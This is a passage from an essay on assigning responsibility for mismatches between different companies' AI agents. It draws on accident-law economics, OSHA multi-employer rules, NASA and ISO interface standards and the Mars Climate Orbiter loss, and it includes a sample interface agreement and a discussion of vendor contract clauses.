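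Platforms have two weaknesses as owners. They can't see private specifications, so a mismatch that affects one pair may look like ordinary lateness. Control of the interface also gives them bargaining power. Zhang and Xu show that a platform free to exclude automated agents can extract money from users and agent providers once they have invested in working with it, and that they invest less because they expect this. They propose to protect access for agents that meet a verifiable standard while letting the platform refuse the rest. A marketplace that owns the meaning of "deadline" needs a similar limit, or it could change the definition to suit its own delivery service. (A protocol steward, which can't compel anyone to use its definitions, usually has no view of the traffic either.)

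Finally, a *joint group* drawn from both companies can see both sets of records and arrange changes on both sides. This suits repairs that need two matching changes, or companies that trade so much that neither would trust the other to decide. It is slow, though, and too elaborate for small orders such as a few boxes of hinges. It also needs a named tie-breaker who decides if the members have not agreed by a fixed date, because otherwise responsibility is again spread across many people.

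### Comparing the repairs in dollars

The following figures are invented. Late hinges cost the furniture maker and the supplier $240,000 a year in idle workshops, rush freight and lost orders. Repairs also have a yearly cost, because somebody has to retest them whenever a vendor updates a model. For $30,000 a year, the supplier can have its agent work back from the arrival date, which removes 90% of the loss. For $20,000, the furniture maker can have its agent check for a confirmed arrival date, which removes 70%. For $120,000, the marketplace can introduce a *schema*, a fixed order format with a definition for each field, which removes 95% of the loss for every pair of companies that trades there.

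| Repair | Cost of repair | Remaining loss for one pair | Total for one pair | Total for 40 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $240,000 | $240,000 | $9,600,000 |
| Supplier's change | $30,000 | $24,000 | $54,000 | $2,160,000 |
| Furniture maker's check | $20,000 | $72,000 | $92,000 | $3,680,000 |
| Platform-wide schema | $120,000 | $12,000 | $132,000 | $600,000 |

For one pair, the supplier's change is best. The furniture maker's check has the lowest price but leaves three times as much loss, and the cheapest preventer is the party with the lowest total of price and remaining loss. Making both changes would be slightly wasteful. If the check caught 70% of the $24,000 loss that the supplier's change leaves, it would save $16,800 but cost $20,000.

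For 40 pairs of different companies, each with the same loss, the schema is easily the best choice because the marketplace pays for it only once. It becomes cheaper than separate supplier repairs at three pairs, when the schema totals $156,000 and the repairs total $162,000. Calabresi and Hirschoff similarly spread the cost of a safeguard over all the accidents it prevents, so a $100 device that prevents ten equal accidents costs $10 per accident.

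The table assumes that each pair has a different supplier. If all 40 pairs had the same supplier, it would need to change its agent only once, and the total for the supplier repair would fall to $990,000. The schema would still cost less, but it would become the cheaper option at eight pairs instead of three. The table also leaves out what traders spend on adapting to the new format. The schema remains cheaper than 40 separate supplier repairs as long as that spending is below $39,000 per pair.

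The supplier should own the interface if only one of its customers has this problem, and the marketplace should own it if the problem is widespread. Either may be unwilling to take this on. The marketplace in the example bears none of the loss, so it needs to charge a fee to cover the cost of the schema. With 40 pairs, $3,000 per pair would be enough. Unlike a group of traders relying on voluntary contributions, the marketplace can refuse service to anyone who doesn't pay.

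### Why a shared loss can go unrepaired

Suppose that the supplier bears 10% of the loss, or $24,000 a year. Its repair would cut that to $2,400. The supplier would spend $30,000 to save $21,600, so it does nothing, even though the repair would save the two companies $216,000 between them. It would have to bear about 14% of the loss before acting alone made sense. (If the $30,000 were a one-off cost, a supplier that expected to trade for two years would save $43,200 and go ahead.)

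Raising the supplier's share to half doesn't solve the problem, because each company then has a reason to wait for the other. If the supplier makes its change, it pays $30,000 for the repair and $12,000 for its half of the remaining loss, or $42,000 in total. If it waits and the furniture maker installs its check, the supplier pays $36,000. The furniture maker would pay $56,000 if it installed its check, but $12,000 if the supplier acted first.

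Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, studied this kind of free riding among people who work together. Border, in *Moral hazard in teams*, sets out the model in lecture notes. Each member of a team puts in some effort at a cost, but only the team's total output x is observable, so each member's pay can depend only on x. A sharing rule gives member *i* an amount sᵢ(x), and the whole output goes to the members:

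s₁(x) + s₂(x) + … + sₙ(x) = x

The team does best if each member adds effort until one more unit costs as much as the extra output it produces. But a self-interested member stops when the cost reaches *his share* of the extra output. The two stopping points coincide only if he keeps all of each extra dollar, and two members can't both do that because their shares add up to one dollar. As Rasmusen (1987) summarises the theorem, no contract that shares out the team's entire output can induce efficient effort from its members.

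The same arithmetic applies to losses. When two companies split a loss equally, each saves only 50 cents for every dollar of loss it prevents, and the incentive to prevent losses shrinks as more parties share them. If eight parties shared the hinge losses equally, the supplier's repair would save each of them $27,000. None would pay the full $30,000 for the repair, even though it would save the group $216,000.

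Holmstrom's solution is for an outsider to run a scheme in which the payments do not balance. The marketplace could fine the supplier the full amount of every loss and keep the money, while the furniture maker still bore its own loss in full. Each company would then gain a full dollar for every dollar of loss prevented, and the supplier would make its repair regardless of what it expected the furniture maker to do. Punitive damages are similar, and *A Simple Model of Efficient Tort* (1998) classes them as a rule under which some parties may pay more than 100% of an accident's cost. The drawback of Holmstrom's scheme is that the marketplace would make money from late hinges.

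Naming an interface owner is less drastic. Holmstrom's problem arises because nobody can observe each member's effort, but the furniture maker can test whether the order agent now allows three days for the lorry. The companies can therefore tie the duty, and any payment, to the repair rather than to the yearly loss. This works less well for diligence, because a test can show that the supplier fixed the date field but not how hard it is looking for the next mismatch.

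One party should have the duty to get the interface repaired, but every party that could help reduce a loss should bear some of it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which draws on the economics of accident law, recommends placing liability on the party that can reduce harm at the lowest cost. It adds that where several parties can each reduce the harm, any party left without liability will tend to invest too little in doing so. A furniture maker that gets full compensation for every late box has little reason to report the first one.

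### When to pay the other side to act

Calabresi's definition of the cheapest cost avoider suggests that whoever happens to bear the cost of an accident should ask which party it would be most worthwhile to "bribe" into changing its behaviour. For the hinges, that party is the supplier, provided the price is acceptable.

If the furniture maker bears 90% of the loss, relying on its own check would cost it $84,800 a year: $20,000 for the check and $64,800 for its share of the remaining loss. If the supplier made its change instead, the furniture maker's share would be only $21,600, so it should be willing to pay the supplier up to $63,200 for the repair. The supplier will want at least $8,400 if it thinks the furniture maker would otherwise do nothing. If it expects the furniture maker to install the check, it will want at least $25,200, because the check would reduce the supplier's losses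 for free.

Any price between $25,200 and $63,200 leaves both companies better off. Together they gain $38,000, the difference between the totals for the two repairs, so the deal makes sense if negotiating and verifying it costs less than that. The furniture maker should make payment depend on the repair passing a test with both agents. If the supplier already bears most of the loss, the furniture maker shouldn't need to pay the supplier.

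Without a deal, the wrong company will probably act. Calabresi and Hirschoff give an example in which the person causing a $100 accident could prevent it for $5 and the victim could prevent it for $50. If the law denies compensation to a victim who could reasonably have avoided the accident, the other person may leave prevention to the victim, which wastes $45. They add that only a world without bargaining costs would avoid this waste. Two companies that already trade with each other have lower bargaining costs than strangers in an accident, so payment is a realistic option here.

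### When the owner cannot change the other side

The serious objection to a single owner is that it may be responsible for problems it has no power to prevent. For example, the supplier may own the interface and have repaired its agent. The furniture maker's vendor then releases an update that makes the purchasing agent enter shipping dates. The hinges now arrive three days early, and the supplier can neither block the update nor see why the dates have changed.

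The party that owns the interface therefore needs rights against the other party. If the supplier is the owner, it should be able to see the purchasing agent's records for disputed orders and the relevant lines of its specification, test against the actual agent, and get notice of updates. It also needs a named person at the furniture maker who has the authority to change the agent and must answer by a set date, and a way to appeal if that person refuses. While it waits for an answer, the supplier should be able to pause automatic orders and have people confirm them. A party that can't get these rights should decline ownership, because it would take the blame for problems without the means to get them fixed.

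These rights answer the objection for companies that have a contract or operate in a marketplace with rules. In open environments, these rights mostly don't exist, so a company can own its side of an interface, but no one can sensibly own the whole interface.

Some proposals go further and assign the duty to a person. *Multi-Agent Coordination Systems*, a campaign proposal from We Need API Liability, describes a logistics company whose agents forecast demand, plan routes, allocate stock and instruct carriers. During a storm, the agents put profitable retail orders ahead of medical supplies, and several hospitals receive critical deliveries late. No single agent makes an obviously wrong decision. The proposal would require the company to name a Responsible Individual for the behaviour of the whole system, including actions that one agent triggers in another. Ideally, this person would redesign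 any coordination that nobody can audit, and send critical priority decisions to a human or to approved rules.

This is a sensible arrangement for a company that deploys all the agents, because the named person's employer can change or disconnect any of them. It is similar to Thompson's proposal for overseers. It needs some adjustment for the hinge orders, because a manager at the furniture maker has no authority over the supplier's software. There, the parties should name a company as the owner, and each company should name a person who can act for it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also describes a problem with naming people. The human supervisor who approves the last step is exposed to liability, while the designer of the memory or retrieval layer that caused the error is not. A named person with no budget and no power to stop the agents would be in the same position as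 that supervisor.

### Different duties for different employers

One owner can't do everything, and US workplace-safety regulation offers a tested way to assign duties to the other parties. A building site may have a dozen employers, and a missing guardrail can endanger people whose own employers can't replace it. The *Multi-Employer Citation Policy* (1999) of the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) sets out which of these employers inspectors may cite. An inspector first identifies each employer's role, then judges whether the employer did enough to meet that role's duties. One employer can have several roles, and an inspector can cite several employers for the same hazard.

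| Role | Who has it | What it must do | Closest match in the hinge orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creating employer | The employer that caused the hazard | Avoid creating hazards, even if only other companies' workers are at risk | A company whose update changes how its agent writes or reads the date |
| Exposing employer | An employer whose own workers face the hazard | Correct it if it has the authority; otherwise ask for a correction, warn its workers and protect them in other ways | The furniture maker, whose workshop waits for the hinges |
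| Correcting employer | An employer responsible for correcting the hazard, often because it installs or maintains safety equipment | Take reasonable care to prevent and discover hazards, and correct them | The interface owner |
| Controlling employer | An employer with general supervisory authority over the site | Take reasonable care to prevent and detect violations, and get others to correct them | The marketplace |

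The policy's examples show what a party should do when it lacks the power to repair a hazard. OSHA would cite a cleaning subcontractor that asks a plant's operator to put guardrails around a large hole, is refused, and keeps working near it without giving its workers any fall protection. It would not cite an electrical subcontractor that repeatedly asks the general contractor to cover some exposed steel bars and meanwhile sends its workers by a different route and tells them to keep as far from the bars as possible. By this standard, a furniture maker that complains to the supplier but keeps ordering as before has not done its part, because it should also be insisting on confirmed arrival dates.

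The duty to correct also has limits. A carpentry contractor responsible for guardrails on a 15-storey project inspects every floor twice a day and repairs any damage immediately. Shortly after the afternoon inspection of one floor, somebody breaks a guardrail and tells no one. An inspector finds the damage early the next morning. The contractor is not at fault, because its system was reasonable and it could not have known about the damage. An interface owner should have the same defence.

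A controlling employer must act on the problems it notices. OSHA would cite a general contractor that keeps pointing out a painter's safety violations but never enforces the rules. A marketplace does much the same when it reminds a supplier about its dates but keeps forwarding orders to it.

A recent case shows that a party can have duties concerning a hazard it neither caused nor controlled. In *TCP Specialists, LLC v. Secretary of Labor*, an opinion by Henderson (2026) for the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., the company was one of three contractors at an oil well. According to *D.C. Circuit Ruled on Exposing Employer Defenses in Multi-Employer Worksite Case*, a summary by Rath and Idzik (2026), another contractor opened one valve to release pressure without closing a second. A corroded pipe burst and whipped about, killing or severely injuring three workers. TCP had not supplied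 the pipe or directed the operation, and it had reported the rising pressure. But it controlled where its own employees stood, and the court rejected its defence.

Tying duties to control may lead companies to avoid control so that they can avoid the duties. Fama Construction, a roofing company in Georgia, hired the same subcontractors for more than ten years. OSHA inspected its sites at least seven times and found safety violations every time. Bloomberg Law's *Multi-Employer OSHA Citation Appeal Meets Eleventh Circuit Doubt* (2025) reports that Fama argued it was "merely a matchmaker" between workers and jobs. But Fama's owners had admitted that they could stop unsafe work and remove roofers from a site. OSHA argued that the company had limited its involvement "likely in an attempt to avoid OSH Act liability", according to a presentation by the law firm Keller and Heckman (2026).

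Fama also said that it would have to hire a supervisor for $50,000 a year, more than its annual profit. The Eleventh Circuit rejected this argument in *Fama Construction, LLC v. U.S. Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission* (2026) because the company had offered no evidence that hiring a supervisor was the only way to comply. The court upheld the citations but did not decide whether the multi-employer policy is valid, because Fama had not properly raised its objections earlier.

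Marketplaces and integrators for AI agents could easily describe themselves as matchmakers, but OSHA looks at the role a company actually plays. In one of its examples, a construction manager's contract denies it any authority over safety, but the manager sets the schedule and settles disputes between subcontractors. OSHA treats it as a controlling employer because those decisions determine whether people work beside an open edge before the guardrails go up. An architect who inspects the work and reports hazards but can't enforce anything is not a controlling employer. A marketplace that sets the order format, ranks the suppliers and holds the payments looks more like the construction manager than the architect.

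The policy does depend on specific written standards, which the hinge orders lack. OSHA can cite creating, correcting and controlling employers only for hazards that violate a specific standard, such as the one that requires guardrails. For other serious hazards, it can cite only the exposing employer, under the General Duty Clause, as it did with TCP. Similarly, if an interface has no written definition of "deadline", nobody has violated anything, and the furniture maker has to protect itself.

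## Writing the interface agreement

An *interface agreement* is a document in which the parties agree on the specification and tests for one interface, how it can be changed, and who is responsible for what, ideally before they connect their agents. It includes the missing definition of "deadline". Two pages are enough for the hinge example. Prices, caps on liability and promises to cover the other side's losses can stay in the supply contract, so that engineers can correct a date field without reopening a negotiation about money.

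### Models from spacecraft, cars and hospitals

NASA's *Interface Management*, a chapter of the agency's systems engineering handbook, deals with projects that several contractors and teams build together. The parties describe each interface in an *interface control document*, which covers its physical, electrical, mechanical and human characteristics. A working group with technical members from each side plans and carries out the interface work. It also records the reasons for each decision and its assumptions when it approved or refused a change. If all sides must approve an interface, they must also all approve any change to it.

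Requiring unanimity can end in deadlock. The Aerospace Corporation's *Interfaces*, guidance for government space programmes, has the government lead the process so that it can resolve conflicts between contractors. The furniture maker and the supplier have no common customer to do this, so they need to choose a tie-breaker themselves.

Under ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), known as ISO 26262, a carmaker and its supplier make a *development interface agreement*. It sets out who is responsible for what, from the first concept until the part goes out of service, and which documents they will exchange. Suppliers do the same with their subcontractors, and so on down the chain. For the related cybersecurity standard, a position paper from VDA, the German car industry's association, marks each document with an S for supplier, a C for customer, or both. For some documents, the supplier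 delivers a short version and keeps the full one at its own site. This would suit a company willing to show its partner the relevant lines of an agent's specification but not the whole document.

The closest match to the hinge orders comes from hospitals. IEC's *Application of risk management for IT-networks incorporating medical devices* (2010), the first edition of the standard IEC 80001-1, applies when no single device manufacturer takes responsibility for the network that connects the devices. It describes a *responsibility agreement*, one or more documents that fully define the responsibilities of everyone involved. The hospital, or whichever organisation is responsible for the network, also names a risk manager, who may be an outside contractor. Manufacturers must tell the hospital what their products need from the network and, according to *Pathways, technology and the patient*, any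 known incompatibilities.

ISO's guidance under the same title (2014) explains how to write such an agreement. An informal memorandum may be enough while the parties are planning, but they may need a legal contract once patients depend on the system. In one example, software upgrades to network switches had already disrupted medical devices. The agreement should settle who notifies whom about an upgrade, when and with what information, and the parties should have a tested way to reverse it.

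| Document | What the parties write down | Who agrees to it |
|---|---|---|
| Interface control document | What the interface consists of, approved changes and the reasons for them | Technical representatives of each side |
| Development interface agreement | Who does which safety work, and which documents they exchange | Customer and supplier, at every level of subcontracting |
| Responsibility agreement | Who manages which risks of the shared network, including upgrades | The hospital, device manufacturers and IT suppliers |

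The hospital model is still a good template for companies that have to share a system none of them controls, but it is no longer current. The second edition of the IEC standard (2021) has a section on assigning roles and accountabilities but no heading for responsibility agreements, and ISO withdrew its guidance in December 2024.

### A specification that nobody checked

A written specification helps little if nobody compares it with what the two sides send each other. The standard example is the Mars Climate Orbiter, which NASA lost in September 1999. Lockheed Martin Astronautics operated the spacecraft, and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) navigated it. Whenever the spacecraft fired its small thrusters to shed unwanted spin from its flywheels, ground software recorded the size of the push in a file, which JPL's navigators used to calculate the trajectory.

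According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), the interface specification required newton-seconds, but the software gave its results in pound-seconds. The navigators' software treated the numbers as newton-seconds and so underestimated the effect of each thruster firing by a factor of 4.45. The errors added up over nine months. The navigators had aimed to pass 226 km above Mars, but later calculations gave an altitude of 57 km, below the minimum of 80 km the spacecraft needed to survive.

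This was an ordinary defect rather than a pure interface failure, because one side departed from a written specification. Sending it back to the people who wrote the file would have corrected the units but not the larger problem. The board found no sign that anyone had tested the software end to end, and the checks on interfaces between ground systems were incomplete or not rigorous enough. NASA's *The Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap* (2009) adds that neither the programmers nor the testers had used the specification properly. In a 1999 statement carried by SpaceNews, the agency said that "the problem here was not the error" but the failure of its systems engineering and checks to detect it.

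JPL was responsible for systems engineering across the whole mission, so it nominally had the duty to check, but the board judged that it did this work inadequately. For the next mission, the board recommended an audit of all data passing between JPL and Lockheed Martin, and a mission systems engineer to connect the teams. An interface agreement should likewise state who compares the live messages with the specification, and how often.

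### Format and meaning

The first clause of an interface agreement fixes the schema, which specifies a message's fields, each field's type and units, and what the receiving agent does if a field is empty. This part is easy, and getting it right can create false confidence. For the first four months of the Orbiter's flight, format errors made the thruster files unusable, so the navigators relied on e-mailed notices of thruster firings. The errors were not fixed until April 1999, and within a week the navigators noticed that the correctly formatted files understated the thrusters' effect.

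The next clause defines each term. Reid and colleagues recommend that the agreement include a shared vocabulary, with terms such as "delivery", "place order" and "authorise payment". A definition should name an event that both companies can observe, with a place and a time. For the hinges, it is safest to call the field the "arrive-by date" instead of the "deadline", and to define it as the last day the goods may reach the furniture maker's loading bay. A worked example with real dates also helps, because engineers who would skim a definition will usually check their software against an example.

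Suppose an order has an arrive-by date of 14 March and a note that reads "the 17th is fine if it saves on freight". The message is valid. A conventional ordering system would print the note and ignore it, but an agent built on a language model might act on it. The companies can remove the notes field or agree that notes never change a date, price or quantity. If a note conflicts with a field, the receiving agent should stop and ask.

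Reid and colleagues propose that both agents issue a structured acknowledgement of the terms, which their principals can review, before either side commits to a transaction. Each acknowledgement should state what the agent will do, not just repeat the order. If the order agent replies only "deadline: 14 March", the purchasing agent can't tell that it has taken the deadline as a shipping date. If it replies that it will ship on 14 March for arrival on 17 March, the purchasing agent can see that the hinges will arrive three days after it needs them.

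### Authority and timing

The parties also need to agree how much each agent may commit its principal to, and when it must check that limit. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company authorises its agent to spend $20,000 on server hardware when it meant $10,000. The company corrects the limit during a negotiation lasting several days, but the agent checked its authority only at the start and closes a deal above the new limit. The agent should have checked again immediately before committing. A limit that only the buyer can see is not much use to the seller, so the agreement should also set a value above which a person at each company approves the order.

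Timing clauses state how quickly an agent must answer and what the other agent should assume if no answer comes. They should also cover repeated messages. If the supplier's acknowledgement goes missing and the purchasing agent sends the order again, the order agent needs a rule to treat two messages with the same order number as one order. Otherwise, the furniture maker will receive twice as many hinges as it wanted.

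Reid and colleagues also suggest a clearance period, during which a principal can still intervene before a transaction becomes final. A longer period is safer but slows the trade. If a lorry takes three days to deliver hinges, a 24-hour clearance period would extend the wait to four, so a couple of hours is probably enough.

### Joint tests and pass marks

The agreement should require both companies to take part in the joint tests that Reid and colleagues recommend, and to share the results. The most valuable test follows one order from beginning to end and compares the day the furniture maker wanted the hinges with the day they would arrive, regardless of whether both logs record a completed order. One such test would have exposed the mismatch over "deadline", because the mismatch affected every order. A similar test would very likely have caught the Orbiter's unit error.

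AI agents also make intermittent errors, so the parties must decide how many trials they need and how many errors they will accept. If an agent misreads a proportion *p* of orders at random, the probability that it makes no errors in *n* test orders is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table applies this formula to a bad agent, which misreads one order in 100, and a good one, which misreads one in 1,000. The last row adds the chance of exactly one error.

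| Pass mark | Chance that the bad agent passes | Chance that the good agent passes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 orders, no errors | 82% | 98% |
| 300 orders, no errors | 5% | 74% |
| 500 orders, at most one error | 4% | 91% |

A test of 20 orders is nearly useless for catching occasional errors. The 300-order test keeps out the bad agent but also fails the good one about a quarter of the time, which will tempt the companies to repeat it until the agent passes. With three attempts, the bad agent has a 14% chance of passing at least once. The 500-order test fails the good agent less often. The agreement should rule out a second attempt until somebody has found the cause of the errors and made a change.

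The calculation assumes that errors are equally likely on every order, which is optimistic. Agents tend to make errors on unusual cases, so passing a test of 500 near-identical orders would be weak evidence that an agent is reliable. The test set needs to include public holidays, split shipments, cancelled orders and notes that contradict a field.

### Notice of changes and version history

A test result holds only until one side changes something. Changes to working practices can matter as much as a new model or a change to the *prompt*, the written instructions that the model receives, but they are easier to overlook. Sunlight pressing on the Orbiter's lopsided solar panel slowly built up spin. The original plan was to turn the spacecraft over once a day to cancel this out, but engineers later decided that the manoeuvre was unnecessary, and nobody told the navigators. The thrusters then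 had to fire 10 to 14 times more often than the navigators expected. In the hinge orders, a switch to a slower haulier would have a similar effect, even if neither agent had changed.

A company can give notice only of changes it knows about. Its vendor may update a model without telling it, and Reid and colleagues point out that a deployer can't see which models its counterparties use unless the agreement requires disclosure. Carmakers deal with this by applying the same duties at every level of subcontracting, so the furniture maker should ask its vendor for at least as much notice as it has promised the supplier. If the vendor refuses, the furniture maker can ask for a fixed version of the model. If it can't get one, it can run a few test orders every morning and look for changes in the results.

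If every small edit required notice and 500 test orders, the companies would soon stop giving notice. IEC's first edition includes a useful *change permit*, which allows a specified type of change without a new risk review, subject to stated constraints. A permit could let the supplier update stock levels and product descriptions but not anything that affects a date. The same standard describes a conflict between strict control of changes and the need to respond quickly to cyberattacks. A reasonable compromise is to let an urgent security fix go live at once, with notice the same day, and have people confirm the orders until the agents pass the test again.

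Each change produces a new version of the agreement, and each order should carry the number of the version it follows. The companies keep the old versions with their test results and, as in NASA's procedure, the reasons for each change. Version numbers also stop the two companies from repairing the same mismatch separately. If version 1.1 redefines the date, both agents switch to the new meaning on the first order marked 1.1, and orders already sent keep the old meaning.

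### Suspension, disputes and named people

Someone must be able to stop the connection and must know in advance when to do so. About an hour before the Orbiter reached Mars, new tracking data put its closest approach as low as 110 km. The mission had a contingency plan for an extra manoeuvre to raise the orbit. Staff discussed it shortly before arrival but did not attempt it, because nobody had completed the analysis, tests and procedures it needed. The board told the next mission to set specific criteria for using such a manoeuvre and to rehearse it if possible.

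For the hinge orders, the agreement could let either company pause automatic ordering after two wrong arrival dates in a month. People would place the orders by hand during a pause, and they should practise this at least once. A right to pause for any reason would be riskier, since the supplier could use it as leverage in a price dispute.

Reid and colleagues recommend a dispute clause for when both companies defend their agents. For high-value commitments, they also recommend naming arbitrators and setting standards of evidence in advance. Even a simple standard, such as accepting the haulier's delivery scan as proof of the arrival date, gives the companies less to argue about.

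Finally, the agreement names the interface owner and a contact at each company. The Orbiter's navigators had noticed for months that their figures did not agree, but they raised the matter informally and by e-mail rather than through the formal system for reporting problems. They consulted the spacecraft engineers on 27 September, four days after the loss, and the error came to light on the 29th. So a problem should stay open until the person who reported it has heard the outcome. Each contact also needs a deputy, because one person can't be on duty around the clock.

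### Partners that nobody listed

Everything so far assumes that the companies know each other before their agents interact. But an orchestrating agent can pick a new supplier in seconds, whereas a carmaker following ISO 26262 is expected to evaluate a supplier's capability before choosing it.

The strictest solution is to let the orchestrating agent choose only from companies that have signed the agreement. This gives up some of the benefit of using such an agent, but it can still choose among those companies on price and delivery date. A marketplace can widen the choice by making one common agreement a condition of joining. According to ISO's hospital guidance, a shared document like this spreads information more widely than separate agreements between pairs, but it offers less privacy and takes more work to update.

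In open environments, the furniture maker may have to write a policy for its own agent instead of an agreement. Reid and colleagues suggest that such a policy cover which counterparties the agent may deal with, how much it may risk, what it must verify first and when it must withdraw. For example, the policy might let the agent spend up to $500 with a supplier it has never used, provided that the supplier's agent acknowledges the right arrival date, and require a signed agreement for anything larger.

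ISO 26262 also has a category for parts that a manufacturer develops without knowing which car they will go into. The manufacturer works from assumptions about how a customer will use the part, and somebody has to validate those assumptions in the actual car. An agent in a public registry is in a similar position. Its publisher can state that it treats dates as arrival dates, and the orchestrating agent can send a test order to check this. A test order may reveal an unintentional mismatch, but it offers little protection against a supplier that behaves well only on small orders.

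Delegation can also bring in an unlisted partner after the two companies have signed. If the supplier's agent passes the order to a subcontractor's agent, the meaning of the arrive-by date may change. The agreement should forbid such delegation unless the subcontractor has accepted the same definitions.

### A sample agreement for the hinge orders

The supplier owns the interface in this example because only one of its customers has the problem. The figures are illustrative, and larger or more dangerous orders would need stricter ones.

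*Interface agreement for hinge orders, version 1.0*

1. *Scope.* This agreement covers orders from the furniture maker's purchasing agent to the supplier's order agent. Prices and compensation remain in the supply contract.
2. *Format.* Every order contains an order number, product code, quantity, price, arrive-by date and the version number of this agreement. The order agent rejects an order with a missing field and treats repeated messages with one order number as one order.
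3. *Meaning.* The arrive-by date is the last day on which the hinges may reach the furniture maker's loading bay, by 16:00 local time. For example, if the lorry takes three days, hinges with an arrive-by date of 14 March leave the warehouse no later than 11 March.
4. *Notes.* A note cannot change any field. If a note and a field conflict, the order agent stops and asks the furniture maker's contact.
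5. *Acknowledgement.* Within ten minutes, the order agent replies with the shipping date and the expected arrival date. The purchasing agent compares the arrival date with the production plan, then confirms or cancels. There is no order without a confirmation, and the furniture maker may cancel for two hours afterwards.
6. *Authority.* The agents may agree orders of up to $5,000. Each checks its current limit immediately before committing. A person at each company approves anything larger.
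7. *Tests.* Before the first live order, and after any change that requires notice, the companies run 500 varied test orders through both actual agents. The agents pass if they produce at most one wrong arrival date and no order above the limit. After a failure, nobody repeats the test until the owner has found the cause and somebody has made a change.
8. *Changes.* Each company gives ten working days' notice of any change to its agent's model, prompt or tools, or to its shipping or receiving arrangements. Stock levels and product descriptions are exempt. An urgent security fix may go live at once, with notice on the same day, and people confirm all orders until the agents pass the test.
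9. *Delegation.* Neither company lets a third party's agent handle these orders unless that party has signed this agreement.
10. *Suspension.* Either contact may pause automatic orders after two wrong arrival dates within 30 days, a failed test or a change without notice. People then place the orders by hand. Automatic orders resume when the agents pass the test.
11. *Owner and contacts.* The supplier owns the interface, and its logistics manager compares ten live orders with clause 3 every month. The furniture maker's purchasing manager reports any wrong arrival date within one working day. Both managers can have their own company's agent changed, both have a deputy, and each answers the other within two working days.
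12. *Disputes.* The haulier's delivery scan settles when the hinges arrived. If the contacts still disagree after five working days, an independent engineer, whom both companies have named in advance, decides what the agreement means.
13. *Records.* Both companies keep every version of this agreement, the test results and the reasons for each change for three years.

Both contacts sign, together with a director of each company.

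Suppose the supplier's engineers forget to update the order agent, and the tests don't catch the mistake. The order agent answers the first order with a shipping date of 14 March and an expected arrival on 17 March, and the purchasing agent cancels the order. The furniture maker has to order again, but its workshop doesn't stand idle.

The agents' vendors have not signed the agreement, so clause 8 is limited by the notice each company can get from its own vendor.

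## Allocating losses and repair costs by contract

The sample interface agreement leaves compensation to the supply contract between the furniture maker and its supplier. But each company also has contracts with its software vendors, and these matter when two agents inside one company fail together.

Suppose the furniture maker buys a planning agent from one vendor and a purchasing agent from another, and hires a consultancy as the integrator to connect them. For a large order of hotel wardrobes, the planning agent requests hinges with a quantity of 20,000. The planning agent's specification counts hinges in pairs and the purchasing agent's counts them singly, so both agents meet their specifications but the workshop gets half the hinges it needs. The failure costs $900,000: $500,000 in lost profit when the hotel chain cancels, $250,000 in wages and rent for an idle workshop, and $150,000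 for extra hinges and air freight in a failed attempt to catch up.

### What each clause does when neither agent was defective

A *warranty* is a vendor's promise that its product matches a description. Both agents match their descriptions, so neither vendor has broken a warranty. According to Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI* (2026), which advises customers, suppliers typically provide software "as is", without even that promise, unless the customer negotiates hard. The furniture maker needed a warranty that covered the two agents working together, for example that the purchasing agent will order as many hinges as the production plan requires. Only the integrator is likely to consider giving one.

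A *service level* is a measurable standard, such as answering 99% of requests within a minute, and the customer usually gets a discount if the vendor misses it. Both agents could have met such a standard on the day of the hinge order. Mayer Brown's *Key Contract Issues in Agentic AI Implementation and Integration Deals* (2026), written for companies that hire integrators, divides performance commitments into four kinds: completing the project, keeping the system running, the agents' own performance, and business results such as lower costs. It warns that a contract that defines success only by how the agents perform may produce working agents but no value. A more useful service level for the furniture maker would be the share of production runs that start with the right parts.

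*Relief for failed dependencies* excuses a vendor that missed a target because something it relied on failed, such as the customer's data or another company's tool. When an interface fails, both vendors can ask for this relief. The purchasing agent's vendor can cite the quantity its agent received, and the planning agent's vendor can cite the order the other agent placed. Mayer Brown would therefore grant relief only if the party reports the failed dependency promptly, explains its effect, limits the damage where commercially reasonable and carries on with unaffected work.

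The vendor should also complete a root-cause analysis, but in Mayer Brown's version the purpose is to verify that the failed dependency caused the missed target, so the vendor can stop once it has shown that the cause lay elsewhere. For interface failures, the clause should require a list of the changes that would have prevented the harm and who controls each one. The clause should also bind vendors that missed no target, since they have no reason to ask for relief.

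An *indemnity* is a promise to cover another party's losses from specified events, usually claims by outsiders. It can apply without a breach, so in principle it suits interface failures better than a warranty does. In practice, Clifford Chance finds that standard indemnities rarely cover an agent's actions, such as sending incorrect orders to a company's suppliers. The published terms of Docker (2026), which sells tools for building and running software, reverse the indemnity by requiring the customer to defend Docker against outsiders' claims over the actions of the customer's agents. Docker indemnifies its customers only against certain patent and copyright claims, and owes nothing if the infringement arises from combining its service with someone else's product and the service alone would not infringe. This is effectively an exclusion for interface failures, though it applies only to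 infringement claims.

A *liability cap* limits how much a vendor pays, and an *exclusion of indirect loss* removes the vendor's liability for certain categories of harm, such as lost profit. Both clauses only reduce liability that already exists.

None of these clauses requires anyone to change an agent. *AI Deliverables and Liability*, by Morgan Lewis, a law firm that advises both customers and vendors, comes closer by suggesting that the first remedy for ordinary defects in what a vendor produces with AI should be to correct or redo the work. However, a vendor can meet every requirement in its contract and still be part of an interface failure. The furniture maker would need an *express duty to repair*, a clause that applies whether or not anyone is in breach and states who pays.

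### Control as a guide to responsibility

Mayer Brown describes three ways to structure a deal with an integrator. The last column below applies them to the hinge quantity.

| Structure | What the company pays for | Who would pay to correct the quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Assist | Time spent working under the company's direction, usually with no promised result | The furniture maker |
| Deliver | A defined result, at a fixed price or in stages | The integrator, if the result includes correct orders; otherwise the furniture maker |
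| Shared | Work whose price depends partly on costs, speed or business results | Both, in proportions they have agreed |

The parties to a deliver structure must define the result before they know what they are building, though the structure looks best for the customer. The integrator also has an incentive to understate the scope to win the deal, and it charges extra for the risk. In Mayer Brown's example of a shared deal, each second cut from a process is worth $100 a month to the company, and the integrator receives $50 of that for a time. A half share gives the integrator only half the incentive, as with the late hinges, but the integrator still loses money for as long as the process works badly. A project can also start with the assist structure and switch once the design is clear.

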